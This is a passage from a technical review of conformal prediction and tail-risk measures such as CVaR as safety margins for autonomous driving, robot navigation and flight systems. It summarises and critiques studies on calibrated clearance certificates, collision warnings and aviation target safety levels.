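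Eom and Ersal extended CRC to spectral risk measures and built the resulting margin into an MPC planner. Their loss is the prediction error minus the margin,

$$L(\lambda)=\|Y-\hat Y\|-\lambda ,$$

which is negative whenever the obstacle stays inside its disc. If the obstacle has radius $R$ and the planner keeps the car at least $R+\lambda$ from the predicted position, the same triangle inequality as before limits the depth by which the car intrudes into the obstacle to $L(\lambda)$. Free space counts as a negative intrusion. Spectral measures are monotone, so if the risk of the loss is at most 0, the risk of the intrusion is too. For CVaR at 90%, the average intrusion in the worst tenth of cases is then no more than zero. Free space in some of those cases can offset an overlap in others, as it can in the planner by Lew and colleagues.

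A spectral measure weights quantiles, whereas CRC averages over cases. To connect the two, Eom and Ersal use the fact that, for a loss with a continuous distribution,

$$\rho(L)=\mathbb{E}\big[L\,w(F(L))\big],$$

where $F(L)$ is the share of losses no larger than $L$. For CVaR at 90%, a case in the worst tenth gets a weight of 10 and every other case gets 0. Calibration then picks the smallest margin for which

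$$\frac{\sum_i w_iL_i(\lambda)+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\;\le\;0 .$$

The rule again assigns the new case the maximum loss $B$, and now also gives it the maximum weight. The weights of the Wang measure have no maximum, so the method cuts them off near the top and lowers the limit on risk to compensate. The true $F$ is unknown, so the method estimates it from a separate set of cases.

In the first simulation, a car had to pass two stationary obstacles whose positions it could only estimate. The estimates were off by an average of 1 m in each of two directions. With 1,000 calibration cases, 100 more to estimate $F$ and a maximum loss of 5 m, the method gave a margin of 2.25 m for CVaR at 90%.

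One can reconstruct this figure. If the worst 100 of the 1,000 cases have a weight of 10, the rule requires their errors to satisfy

$$\sum_{\text{worst }100}(e_i-\lambda)+5\le 0,$$

so $\lambda$ is the mean of the worst tenth of errors plus $5/100=0.05$ m. From the error distributions in the simulation, the worst tenth should average about 2.2 m. The method therefore found the tail average of the errors and added five centimetres because the data were finite.

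The margin for the Wang measure with $\gamma=1.5$ was 2.36 m. By a similar rough calculation, the measure itself is only about 2.1 m for these errors. Most of the difference is probably due to the measure's weights, which grow without limit. So the measure with the lower risk figure had the wider margin.

In the second test, an obstacle came straight towards the car at constant speed. The predictor was off by 0.5 m in each direction, and the planner used a separate margin for each of ten look-ahead steps. Eom and Ersal ran 1,000 simulations and compared their planner with one that computed CVaR from 100 futures sampled from the biased predictor.

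| Result | CVaR from sampled futures | Calibrated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the risk limit | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average time to compute a plan | 104.9 ms | 49.9 ms |

For each run, Eom and Ersal drew 10,000 observations of that run's obstacle and checked whether the CVaR was above zero at any step. A run could therefore break the risk limit without hitting the obstacle. The calibrated planner exceeded the limit in 6% of runs because its guarantee is an average over all obstacle trajectories. The shorter computing time also matters because the planner has to update every 100 ms. Calibration happens before the drive, so the planner doesn't have to sample possible futures while driving.

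### Does the study show that CVaR is the better target?

Eom and Ersal rely on a theorem for weights that depend only on the prediction. Their weights depend on the loss, so the new case's weight is unknown in advance, and a case's weight could in general change with $\lambda$. One can repair the argument for the loss in these tests, because changing $\lambda$ shifts every loss by the same amount, so the losses stay in the same order and each case keeps its weight. Giving the new case the maximum weight only adds caution. A weighted version of the usual exchangeability argument then shows that the margin, averaged over calibration sets, is at least the true CVaR of the errors. If the loss were computed from the drive itself, the order could change with $\lambda$, and this repair would fail.

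The repaired argument still requires the true loss distribution, but the algorithm has only an estimate. In about one in ten estimation sets of 100 cases, the estimated cut-off for the worst tenth is low enough to mark off the worst 15% or more. At 15%, the rule would average the worst 150 calibration errors instead of the worst 100, and the static-obstacle margin would be about 2.16 m, slightly less than the true CVaR. This error is small, and Eom and Ersal saw no meaningful improvement with 1,000 estimation cases, but it means the finite-sample guarantee doesn't strictly hold for the algorithm they ran. A designer who only wants CVaR can avoid the problem by using the rule by Yeh and colleagues, which by a rough calculation would have given nearly the same margin. The new method is more useful for measures such as Wang's, which that rule doesn't cover.

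The comparison with the sampling planner is uneven because that planner received a biased predictor and no recorded errors to correct it with. It therefore measured the tail of the wrong distribution, much like the campus model at the railway station. Its failures show that calibration matters, but not which quantity to calibrate.

The study doesn't include the natural comparison, an ordinary conformal margin. For the stationary obstacles, ordinary conformal prediction would give a margin of about 2.0 m at 10% miscoverage and about 2.25 m at 3%. The second is the same as the CVaR margin, and the planner uses only the radius of the disc, so it would have driven identically. CVaR should produce a noticeably different margin when rare errors are far larger than common ones, but the random errors in both simulations were normally distributed.

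A simpler correction, subtracting the average error from the position estimates before calibration, would also have helped. It would have reduced the CVaR margin for the stationary obstacles from 2.25 m to about 1.1 m, which could decide whether the car fits through a gap. Without this correction, calibration covers the bias by widening the disc in every direction, including those in which the predictor never errs.

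### Certifying the clearance of a chosen trajectory

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, instead calibrate the clearance of the trajectory that the planner selects. They tested the method on nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives, with PDM-Closed, a planner that proposes 15 trajectories for the next four seconds and picks one.

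Clearance between two cars is the distance between two rectangles, which may point in different directions. Chang and Ahmed replace it with a quantity that is easier to compute and never larger. They measure the gap between the rectangles along the length of the car, $h_1$, and across its width, $h_2$, and take the larger of the two. Suppose two parallel cars, each 4.8 m long and 2 m wide, have their centres 7 m apart lengthwise and 3 m apart sideways. The gaps are 2.2 m and 1 m, so the method uses 2.2 m, while the true distance between the nearest corners is 2.42 m. To make the quantity smooth enough for an optimiser, they use

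$$h=\frac1a\ln\big(e^{ah_1}+e^{ah_2}\big)-\frac{\ln 2}{a},$$

which never exceeds the larger gap. With $a=10$ per metre, $h$ is 2.13 m in the example. For a whole trajectory, $h$ is the smallest value over all moments and all other road users. A lower limit on $h$ is therefore also a lower limit on the true clearance, whatever the quality of the predictions.

Calibration runs the complete planner on each recorded session, lets it select a trajectory, and only then looks up what the other road users did. The score is the predicted clearance of the selected trajectory minus its clearance in the recording, so a large score means that the planner was too optimistic. The usual conformal quantile of the scores serves as a correction $q$. For a new session it certifies a clearance of

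$$\text{predicted clearance}-q .$$

The realised clearance is at least this large with probability $1-\eta$. Because selection happens before scoring, the guarantee covers the chosen trajectory without the extra assumption that *JEPA-Shield* needed. The predictor handles at most 12 road users, but the realised clearance counts every vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle in the recording, so the scores also include the effect of road users that the predictor ignored. A session with several planning moments gets the worst of their scores, so those moments can depend on each other in any way.

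The study used 300 sessions, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with one planning moment per session, and split them evenly between calibration and testing. Chang and Ahmed compared two ways of predicting clearance. One uses a single predicted future, and the other averages the worst 10% or 30% of clearances over many sampled futures (CVaR at 90% or 70%). A trajectory receives a certificate if its certified clearance is not negative. The certificate is false if the car's rectangle would actually have overlapped another road user's.

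| Target miscoverage | Predicted clearance | Correction $q$ | Coverage | Certificates | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Single future | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
| 10% | CVaR at 70% | 0.03 m | 96.0% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| 10% | CVaR at 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | Single future | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| 5% | CVaR at 70% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 86.0% | 2.0% |
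| 5% | CVaR at 90% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

The correction shrinks because CVaR already lowers the clearance estimate where the sampled futures disagree. Suppose a car has a predicted clearance of 1.2 m both on a quiet street, where the sampled futures are all similar, and at a busy junction, where some are much worse. With a single future, the method subtracts 1.43 m from both and certifies neither. CVaR might be 1.1 m on the street and −0.5 m at the junction, so after a correction of 0.03 m, the method certifies only the street. This test on recordings of real traffic thus combines a model that ranks scenes with data that set the overall scale.

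The guarantee doesn't depend on using CVaR, which is a heuristic input. The proof would work equally well with the smallest sampled clearance or any other number that the planner can compute in advance. The guarantee is ordinary coverage of 90% or 95%, so it still doesn't account for how bad an overlap is. Chang and Ahmed clearly distinguish the heuristic from the guarantee. They didn't test CVaR against another pessimistic input, such as a low quantile of the sampled clearances, so the benefit may come from using many sampled futures cautiously rather than from averaging the tail.

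### Where the extra certificates came from

At 10% miscoverage, using CVaR instead of a single future raised the number of certificates from 103 to 131 out of 150. The number of false certificates rose from 1 to 3, or from about 1% to 2.3% of the certificates issued. This is within the guarantee, which limits false certificates as a share of all sessions, and both figures are far below 10%. Three false certificates are too few to establish that the rate rose, but an increase would be expected from a method that certifies more plans.

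Most of the gain seems to come from Singapore. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, with 50 sessions for calibration and 50 for testing, CVaR at 90% changed the certificate rate from 88% to 90% in Boston, from 92% to 90% in Pittsburgh, and from 60% to 88% in Singapore. They trace the initial 60% to several large errors in the Singapore calibration data, which raised the single-future correction there to 2.70 m. With 50 sessions, the correction is the 46th smallest score, so five bad sessions are enough to set it. CVaR evidently predicts such cases well, but the size of the improvement could be quite different in another sample.

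It is also unclear which trajectories the study certified. Chang and Ahmed say that they left PDM-Closed's selection unchanged, but they also report on their own selection rule, which first filters the candidates by predicted clearance. This rule chose a different trajectory from PDM-Closed in about 90% of the 300 sessions. If it produced the results in the table, the CVaR estimate affected both which trajectories were evaluated and how.

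As in the test by Meng and colleagues, the other road users couldn't respond to the planner's trajectory, so the clearances in the study may differ from those in live traffic.

Chang and Ahmed also let a version of the method drive in simulation, in 50 scenarios where the other road users again followed their recordings. The method kept PDM-Closed's choice if the predicted clearance was not negative, and otherwise switched to the best-scoring alternative that met this condition. It kept PDM-Closed's choice at 93.2% of the 5,409 planning moments. The collision metrics didn't change, the average smallest clearance rose from 1.223 to 1.238 m, and the overall driving score fell from 0.9437 to 0.9403, mainly because the car made less progress. Chang and Ahmed don't claim that these differences show improved safety.

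The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this test, because the simulated driver used the predicted clearance without the correction $q$, and because each switch changed the situations the driver met next. To extend the guarantee, an engineer would have to keep the complete driving policy fixed, run it through whole sessions and calibrate on the worst moment of each.

### Warnings that miss few dangers

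A limit on false certificates as a share of all drives can be easy to meet when danger is rare. If 5% of plans would lead to an overlap, a system that certified every plan would satisfy a 10% limit. A driver would rather know what share of dangerous situations the system fails to flag.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, give a guarantee of that kind for a system that warns a driver who is about to get too close to another road user. The guarantee is that at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of dangerous situations occur without a warning. To calibrate the system, the engineer uses only recorded situations that turned out to be dangerous and notes the distance the predictor expected in each. The system then warns whenever a new predicted distance is low enough to fit among those distances.

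For example, suppose the engineer has 19 dangerous recordings, and the largest predicted distance among them is 6 m. The system warns at any predicted distance up to 6 m. By the usual rank argument, there is a one in 20 chance that a new dangerous situation has a predicted distance above 6 m and triggers no warning. The algorithm by Luo and colleagues is slightly more conservative and needs at least 20 dangerous cases for a 5% limit. They recommend about 30, so that the system doesn't warn more often than necessary.

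They contrast this with a standard statistical guarantee, which would need a number of cases proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Their formula gives about 600 cases for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. The gap is partly due to the inequality they chose, since an exact binomial test needs only 59 cases if a fixed warning rule misses none of the recorded dangers. Needing 20 cases instead of 59 is still a useful reduction, because each case is a near-collision that somebody had to record.

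The guarantee that needs fewer examples is weaker because, although each dangerous situation has a low chance of going without a warning, missed warnings can cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one such situation, but concede that it may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. They found that the misses were not highly correlated in two sets of real driving data. They also report false alarms in less than 1% of safe situations for many of their settings, with only about 50 dangerous examples for calibration in most experiments.

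False alarms can be much more common when the predictor is poor. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose model a text instruction and a camera image with the planned path drawn on it. The model had to judge whether following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. They calibrated dangerous and safe cases separately, as Luo and colleagues' approach requires for the dangerous ones, and gave more weight to recorded scenes that resembled the new one.

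The test used two models and 15,321 images from CARLA, in scenarios that the calibration data didn't include. The target was to flag 90% of the paths that led to a collision.

| Monitor | Colliding paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

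When the monitors used a single threshold for both kinds of case, they flagged only 70.9% and 66.7% of the colliding paths. Only about one image in six showed a colliding path, so a guarantee averaged over all images can hold even when the monitors miss many of those paths.

The calibrated monitors came close to the target by raising the alarm very often. Based on the test-set counts, about three quarters of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms were false, and the share would be higher in ordinary traffic, where dangerous plans are much rarer. A planner that braked at each alarm would make little progress. The guarantee also assumes that the images are exchangeable, but many of the images were successive frames of the same drive. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption might not hold and rely on the observed rates instead.

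### When there is too little time to predict everyone

A planner in a crowd may not have time to run its best predictor on every person. In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, Yang, Lee and Han (2025) use an accurate, slow predictor for the obstacles most likely to cause a collision and a fast, rough one for the rest. Each predictor has its own conformal margins, which are larger for the rough one. If time still runs out, the planner ignores the lowest-risk obstacles.

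The method uses a model-based risk figure to decide which predictor each obstacle gets. It treats the prediction error as normally distributed, with a spread chosen to match the conformal margin at the required coverage. It then adds up the probabilities that the obstacle comes too close at each step over the horizon. The error may not be normally distributed, but the risk figure only affects how computing time is allocated, and the safety claim depends on the conformal margins.

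For each time budget, Yang and colleagues ran 500 simulations of a small wheeled robot among 40 moving obstacles. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision and, in brackets, the average number of steps in those runs.

| Time for predictions | Both predictors | Accurate predictor only | Fast predictor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 93.0% (167) | 71.0% (120) | 93.8% (193) |
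| 45 ms | 96.0% (174) | 94.2% (164) | 94.4% (193) |
| 60 ms | 97.0% (175) | 97.4% (170) | 95.8% (195) |

When time was short, the accurate predictor could handle only a few obstacles, and the robot ran into the others. The fast predictor covered nearly all of them but made the robot take longer detours. The combination was about as safe as the better of the two at each of these time budgets. Yang and colleagues point out that the low step counts at 30 ms are partly misleading, because the robot failed in many of the hard scenes that would have taken more steps.

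The guarantee applies only to obstacles that the planner keeps, so a collision with a dropped obstacle doesn't violate it. Covering 40 kept obstacles at each of 30 steps with a total miscoverage of 5% takes at least 23,999 calibration trajectories, because the union bound leaves about 0.004% for each obstacle at each step. The margins are also calibrated on obstacles in general, but the planner applies them to those it has selected as risky, and people who walk towards a robot may be harder to predict than the average pedestrian.

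### Deciding when to change the plan

In *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, Suganda and Hu (2026) use CVaR to decide when a robot should abandon its current plan. A safety filter already adjusts each command just enough to keep the robot from approaching an obstacle too quickly. But a filter that keeps correcting the same bad plan can leave the robot with no safe command. Their method therefore also computes the CVaR of the predicted safety violation for each obstacle at each future step, divides it by a reference size, caps each result at 1 and adds them up. If the total exceeds a budget, the method evaluates plans that slow the robot down, shift it sideways or take it behind the obstacle.

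The margins in both parts come from adaptive conformal inference and grow when recent predictions have been poor. Suganda and Hu switched these components on and off in 100 simulated runs per scenario. The robot crossed a crowd of 30 obstacles in one scenario and faced 12 obstacles in the other, where the prediction errors became larger and heavier-tailed during the run. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

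| Controller | Crowd | Changing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter alone | 81% | 97% |
| With CVaR, no conformal margins | 24% | 96% |
| With conformal margins, no CVaR | 20% | 37% |
| With both | 4% | 12% |
| With both, and replanning when risk is high | 3% | 2% |

CVaR without calibration helped a great deal in the crowd but hardly at all once the errors changed, as expected when the model used to compute it no longer fits. Adding CVaR to the conformal margins reduced collisions further in both scenarios. This is the most direct evidence from these driving and navigation tests that a tail measure adds something to a coverage margin. It isn't conclusive, because the conformal margins always targeted 10% miscoverage, and a stricter target might have achieved the same reduction.

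The timing of replanning also mattered. In the runs with changing errors, the risk-triggered robot collided 2% of the time, while a robot that replanned almost as often but at fixed intervals collided 9% of the time. Caution again had a drawback, as the risk-triggered robot ran out of time in 12% of those runs. It reached its goal in 86%.

Suganda and Hu prove that the total risk is an upper limit on the probability of a violation of at least the reference size if the predicted distribution is correct. In practice the total is too large to be a useful limit, since a probability can't exceed 1. It averaged between 35 and 39 in a sensitivity test with a horizon of 12 steps. The total works as an alarm whose level the designer has to tune, and Suganda and Hu claim no conformal guarantee for the running system.

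The method was also tested on a small physical robot, with ten runs per controller. With the safety filter alone, the robot collided every time. It reached the goal in six runs using the filter with CVaR and conformal margins, and in nine using the full method. The obstacles in these runs existed only in the robot's software, and those in the simulations didn't react to the robot.

None of these studies reports an operator using such a guarantee on public roads. The studies by Chang and Ahmed and by Luo and colleagues came closest to real traffic because they used recordings of it, but the method did not control the car that made the recording in either study.

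## How are calibrated margins and risk criteria used in flight?

Aviation regulators limit accidents per flight hour. The conformal methods in four recent flight studies instead limit missed alerts or miscoverage, and none converts its guarantee into an accident rate. Researchers tested all four methods in simulation or on recorded data, not on an aircraft in flight.

### Criteria that aviation already uses

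A target level of safety is the highest accident rate that regulators accept for an airspace or operation. *Review of Current State of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Other Advanced Techniques* (Sherry, Shortle and colleagues, 2023), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that regulators set this rate according to what society accepts. At high altitudes where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, the target is at most $5\times10^{-9}$ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours, according to the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026). Technical faults, such as altimeter errors, may account for at most half of this limit, which also covers operational errors, such as a pilot climbing without clearance.

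Accidents are too rare for anyone to check this rate by counting them, so monitoring agencies calculate it. Their model treats aircraft as boxes that collide when they overlap in all three dimensions at once. For aircraft flying the same way on parallel tracks, the number of collisions per flight hour is

$$N=E\,\frac{\lambda_x}{d_x}\,p_y\,p_z\left(\frac{\dot x}{2\lambda_x}+\frac{\dot y}{2\lambda_y}+\frac{\dot z}{2\lambda_z}\right).$$

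Here $E$ is the average number of other aircraft within a distance $d_x$ along the route, the $\lambda$s are the dimensions of the box, $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the probabilities of sideways and vertical overlap, and the dotted letters are relative speeds. The bracket converts the probability of overlap at a given moment into a number of collisions per hour. Suppose two other aircraft are within 120 nautical miles along the route, the aircraft are 60 m long, $p_y$ is 0.5 and the bracket is 400 per hour. To keep $N$ below $2.5\times10^{-9}$, $p_z$, the probability that height errors cancel the 1,000-foot gap, must be below about 2 in 100 million.

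For operational errors, the agencies also count how long an aircraft stayed at the wrong height and how many flight levels it crossed. PARMO, which monitors the Pacific, recorded 90 large height deviations in 2024, totaling 880.5 minutes at the wrong level, and estimated that the risk exceeded the target. In the airspace around Australia, the share of deviations that put an aircraft at an unprotected level rose from 35% in 2023 to half in 2024. Yet the estimated risk fell from $1.51\times10^{-9}$ (Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency, *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby*) to $0.92\times10^{-9}$.

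The target level of safety is therefore a limit on expected loss, where each fatal accident counts as a loss of 1. Sherry and colleagues note that collision risk models usually measure only frequency, because they assume that every mid-air collision is catastrophic. Severity matters more for the events that come before a collision. CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, describes in *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026) how providers count losses of separation as a proxy for collision risk and try to judge how severe each one was.

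The risk ratio measures how much a collision avoidance system helps. The NASA report *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data* defines it as the probability of a mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Simulations often use near mid-air collisions instead, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) sorts these into those that the system resolves, leaves unresolved or induces. If a system resolves 90 of 100 near mid-air collisions but induces five new ones, its risk ratio is $(10+5)/100=15\%$.

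MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) used 500,000 simulated encounters to test TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. When both aircraft followed its instructions, the risk ratio was 1.61% for version 7.0 and 1.59% for version 7.1.

A miscoverage of 1.59% would mean something different, because miscoverage counts prediction errors whether or not another aircraft was nearby. The risk ratio compares outcomes with and without the system, so it also counts harm that the system causes. Neither figure is an accident rate, and the risk ratio needed to meet a target collision rate depends on how often aircraft would collide without the system. For a target of $5\times10^{-9}$ collisions per flight hour, the risk ratio must be at most 5% if the rate without the system is $10^{-7}$, and at most 0.5% if it is $10^{-6}$.

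### Warning a pilot and finding a runway

Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to learn how an aircraft behaves, and they need to know when to stop. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert designed to sound at least 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Like the driving alert by Luo and colleagues, it limits the share of dangerous cases without a timely warning.

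A linear model uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. The monitor then compares the prediction's squared distances to the nearest example from an unsafe run and the nearest example from a safe run. Calibration on 50 simulated unsafe runs sets how close a prediction must be to the unsafe examples to trigger the alert. With 50 runs, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is one in 51, or about 2%.

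Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten sets of runs and tested the monitor on 500 simulated trajectories. The miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. A simpler alert based on predicted sideways acceleration raised no more false alarms in safe runs than the monitor did. The monitor's more complicated score would be useful where engineers can't compute the safety limit during flight, for example if that limit depends on a slow analysis of structural loads.

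The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is like a random draw from the aircraft in the simulator, which is a strong assumption for a test flight meant to discover how the aircraft differs from its model. In this simulation, an aircraft also follows the same path every time it flies the same manoeuvre, so a 5% miss rate means that one dangerous aircraft in 20 gets no timely warning however often it repeats the manoeuvre. 0.25 seconds is roughly the time a person needs to react to a simple signal, which leaves almost no time to move the controls. The test didn't include a pilot's response.

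When a runway is detected in a camera image, the detected box must contain the whole runway, because later stages of the landing system work out the aircraft's position from the runway's corners and become unreliable when fewer than three are visible. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to move each side of the box outwards. It allows 30% miscoverage in total, so the union bound gives each side 7.5%. On stored real and synthetic images, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, with an average margin of 7 to 12 pixels per side.

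They also propose a stricter version of average precision, a standard score that combines how many detections are correct with how many objects the detector finds. The usual version counts a detection as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Theirs also requires the detection to contain the whole true box. Before calibration, one detector scored 96.9% on the usual version and 0.8% on the stricter one. Calibration raised the stricter score to 56.9%. The score is only used to evaluate detectors, and the conformal guarantee doesn't bound it.

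A designer could also use CRC here to limit the average of a graded loss, the share of the runway left outside the box, because that share never rises as the box grows. Zouzou and colleagues don't try this, and their 30% miscoverage is far too high for a landing system. The calibration also needs a detected box to compare with the true one, so it can't correct for a runway that the detector misses completely.

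### Margins that steer the aircraft

In a cave, too wide a margin can close the only way through. Most planners surround obstacles with convex shapes, which have no hollows, so a convex region around a curved cave wall can cover the space where a drone needs to fly. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCORE*, instead calibrate the perceived distance to the nearest surface at each point in space. If $\hat\varphi(x)$ is that distance, $r$ is the clearance the drone needs and $\delta$ is the conformal margin, the drone must avoid every point where

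$$\hat\varphi(x)\le r+\delta .$$

This region follows the shape of the wall. With the same margin, it lies inside any convex region around the same obstacles, but it may need a larger margin to reach the same coverage. Kim and Kim therefore measured the gain in free space on laser scans of a real cave. At 90% coverage, their region left 10% more than the tightest convex shape and 35% more than a box. They then simulated 50 flights through the cave with each region, in fog of varying density.

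| Region | Flights that reached the goal safely | Flights that touched a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the wall | 49 | 0 |
| Tightest convex shape | 35 | 14 |
| Box | 27 | 2 |

The larger regions didn't make the flights safer. On ten flights, a convex region narrowed the way out near the start so much that the planner's optimiser produced physically impossible trajectories. This is another case where a wider margin can increase the loss. However, all the flights used one cave and one planner, and a different optimiser might have stopped the drone instead.

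Kim and Kim point out that if fog prevents a sensor from seeing part of the scene, no finite margin can certify coverage there. They therefore claim coverage only for obstacles that are in view, unobstructed and within range. Combining laser and thermal sensors raised the share of the space near obstacles that the method could certify from 44% to 62% in clear air, and from 27% to 37% at a visibility of about 8 m. In that fog, the drone needs another rule for the remaining 63%, such as treating everything unseen as solid.

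A fixed margin for perception is also unreliable in fog. In recordings of real bad weather, a fixed margin of 2.4 m covered 76% of cases in dense fog. A margin that grew as the laser sensor received fewer reflections covered 93% of those cases and averaged 3.2 m.

In aerial refuelling, the aircraft must make contact with a target instead of avoiding it. Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, simulated an aircraft steering its probe into a 1.1 m wide ring that a tanker tows on a hose. Their MPC planner aims for a point within 0.389 m of the centre, both sideways and vertically. A conformal margin for errors in the estimated position reduces that allowance by 0.118 m sideways and 0.093 m vertically. A second margin, calculated from a model of disturbances and the aircraft's response, reduces it by 0.267 m in both directions. The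 remaining allowance is 3 mm sideways and 29 mm vertically.

In 50 runs with each controller, the probe crossed within 0.30 m of the centre 34 times with no margin, 38 with the conformal margin, 43 with the model-based margin and 45 with both. The aircraft had to roll more to achieve this, with the typical roll command rising from 0.22° to 0.48°. Most of the improvement came from the model-based margin, and the two extra successes from adding the conformal margin could easily be due to chance.

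Jang and colleagues calibrate the conformal margin for 90% coverage using 481 samples from seven simulated flights. They acknowledge that these samples are not exchangeable with new ones, because samples from the same flight depend on one another and the controller later changed. On one further flight, the region contained the true position in 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%. This result is encouraging, but because the samples come from a single flight, it is closer to one independent test than to 790. If each flight counted as a single case, seven flights could guarantee at most 87.5% coverage.

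| Study | What counts as a miss | Share of what | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | No alert 0.25 s before danger | Dangerous runs | Simulated manoeuvres |
| Zouzou and colleagues | Part of the runway outside the box | Detected runways | Stored images |
| Kim and Kim | Clearance overestimated by more than the margin | Small cells of observed space | Cave scans, weather recordings and simulated flights |
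| Jang and colleagues | True position outside the region | Moments close to contact | Simulated flights |

None of the four studies limits expected loss or CVaR with a finite-sample guarantee, and their percentages aren't comparable. A drone passes thousands of cells on one flight, so 10% miscoverage per cell doesn't mean 10% of flights are unsafe. The 50 simulated flights with the wall-following region had no collisions, which shows only that the collision rate in those conditions is below about 6% per flight, with 95% confidence.

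### From miscoverage to accidents per flight hour

Suppose a landing system has 5% miscoverage per approach and an aircraft makes one approach every two flight hours. That gives 0.025 misses per flight hour. Sherry and colleagues break collision risk into the probability of a dangerous situation and the probability that it ends in a collision. The same reasoning for landing gives

$$\text{accidents per hour from misses}=0.5\times0.05\times P(\text{accident}\mid\text{miss}).$$

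If one miss in 1,000 leads to a fatal accident, the fatal accident rate is $2.5\times10^{-5}$ per flight hour. That is 5,000 times the target for vertical separation, used here only for scale. To meet that target, at most one miss in five million could lead to a fatal accident. The 5% guarantee is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which rate applies. Accidents without a miss would add to the total.

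A probability of one in five million is too small to measure directly. Even with no accidents, it would take about 15 million misses, and so 300 million approaches, to show with 95% confidence that the probability is that low. Rare harm limits CRC in the same way. Engineers can estimate the probability in stages. Suppose half of all misses are in a dangerous direction, one in 1,000 of those is large enough to cause a crash if nobody intervenes, and the crew fails to correct one in 100 of the large ones. The probability of an accident after a miss is then 5 in a million. The resulting rate is $1.25\times10^{-7}$ per flight hour, still 25 times the target.

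Each stage needs different data:

- Flight records give the number of approaches per hour. For encounters between aircraft, the NASA report used 21 days of US radar data from 2012, then added about 20,000 simulated drone flights to see how often they would meet other traffic.
- The calibration set gives the direction and size of the errors beyond the margin. But 1,000 approaches with 5% miscoverage contain only about 50 misses, too few to show how often very large errors occur.
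- A flight simulator can show which errors would cause a crash if nobody intervened. Engineers have to include the complete control system, because it may correct an error or make it worse, and they may need rare-event simulation to find the few cases that matter.
- Records of aborted landings and tests with pilots show how often the crew or another system catches the problem. The risk ratio of TCAS provides similar information for encounters between aircraft.

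For drones in the EU's "specific" category, EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets out a method that requires operators to have evidence in proportion to the risk of the operation.

The failure rate for each stage can't simply be an average over all approaches, because fog that hides the runway from the camera can also hide it from the pilot. If the crew fails to correct one in five large errors, instead of one in 100, in the conditions where misses usually happen, the accident rate in the example is 20 times as high, which is 500 times the target. The records therefore have to show how often the crew intervenes successfully after the camera system has failed.

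## How can a safety margin be validated?

To validate a safety margin, engineers must check that the calibration is correct, its assumptions hold in use, and the vehicle is safe. A few hundred held-out drives are enough for a useful check of the calibration. Checking the assumptions takes continual monitoring, because traffic changes and people react to a new margin. Showing that the vehicle is safe usually takes more driving than anyone can do, so engineers also need simulation and a reasoned argument.

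### Testing the calibration

The basic test applies the finished margin to recorded cases that played no part in training or calibration, and counts how often the guarantee holds. Chang and Ahmed kept 150 nuPlan sessions for this purpose. With a 90% target and a single predicted future, the certified clearance held in 140 of them, or 93.3%. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $m$ independent tests, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

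$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/m}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2m}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}+\frac{z^2}{4m^2}}\right),\qquad z=1.96 .$$

The interval here runs from about 88% to 96%. Because it extends below 90%, the test can't confirm that this margin meets its target. Confirming this would have taken 143 successes in 150 sessions, or a 93.3% success rate over about 310 sessions.

A result below 90% wouldn't prove that the calibration was wrong. With 150 calibration cases, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points across calibration sets. A test on 150 cases adds a sampling error of about the same size. The observed coverage of a correct implementation therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a result of 86% wouldn't be unusual.

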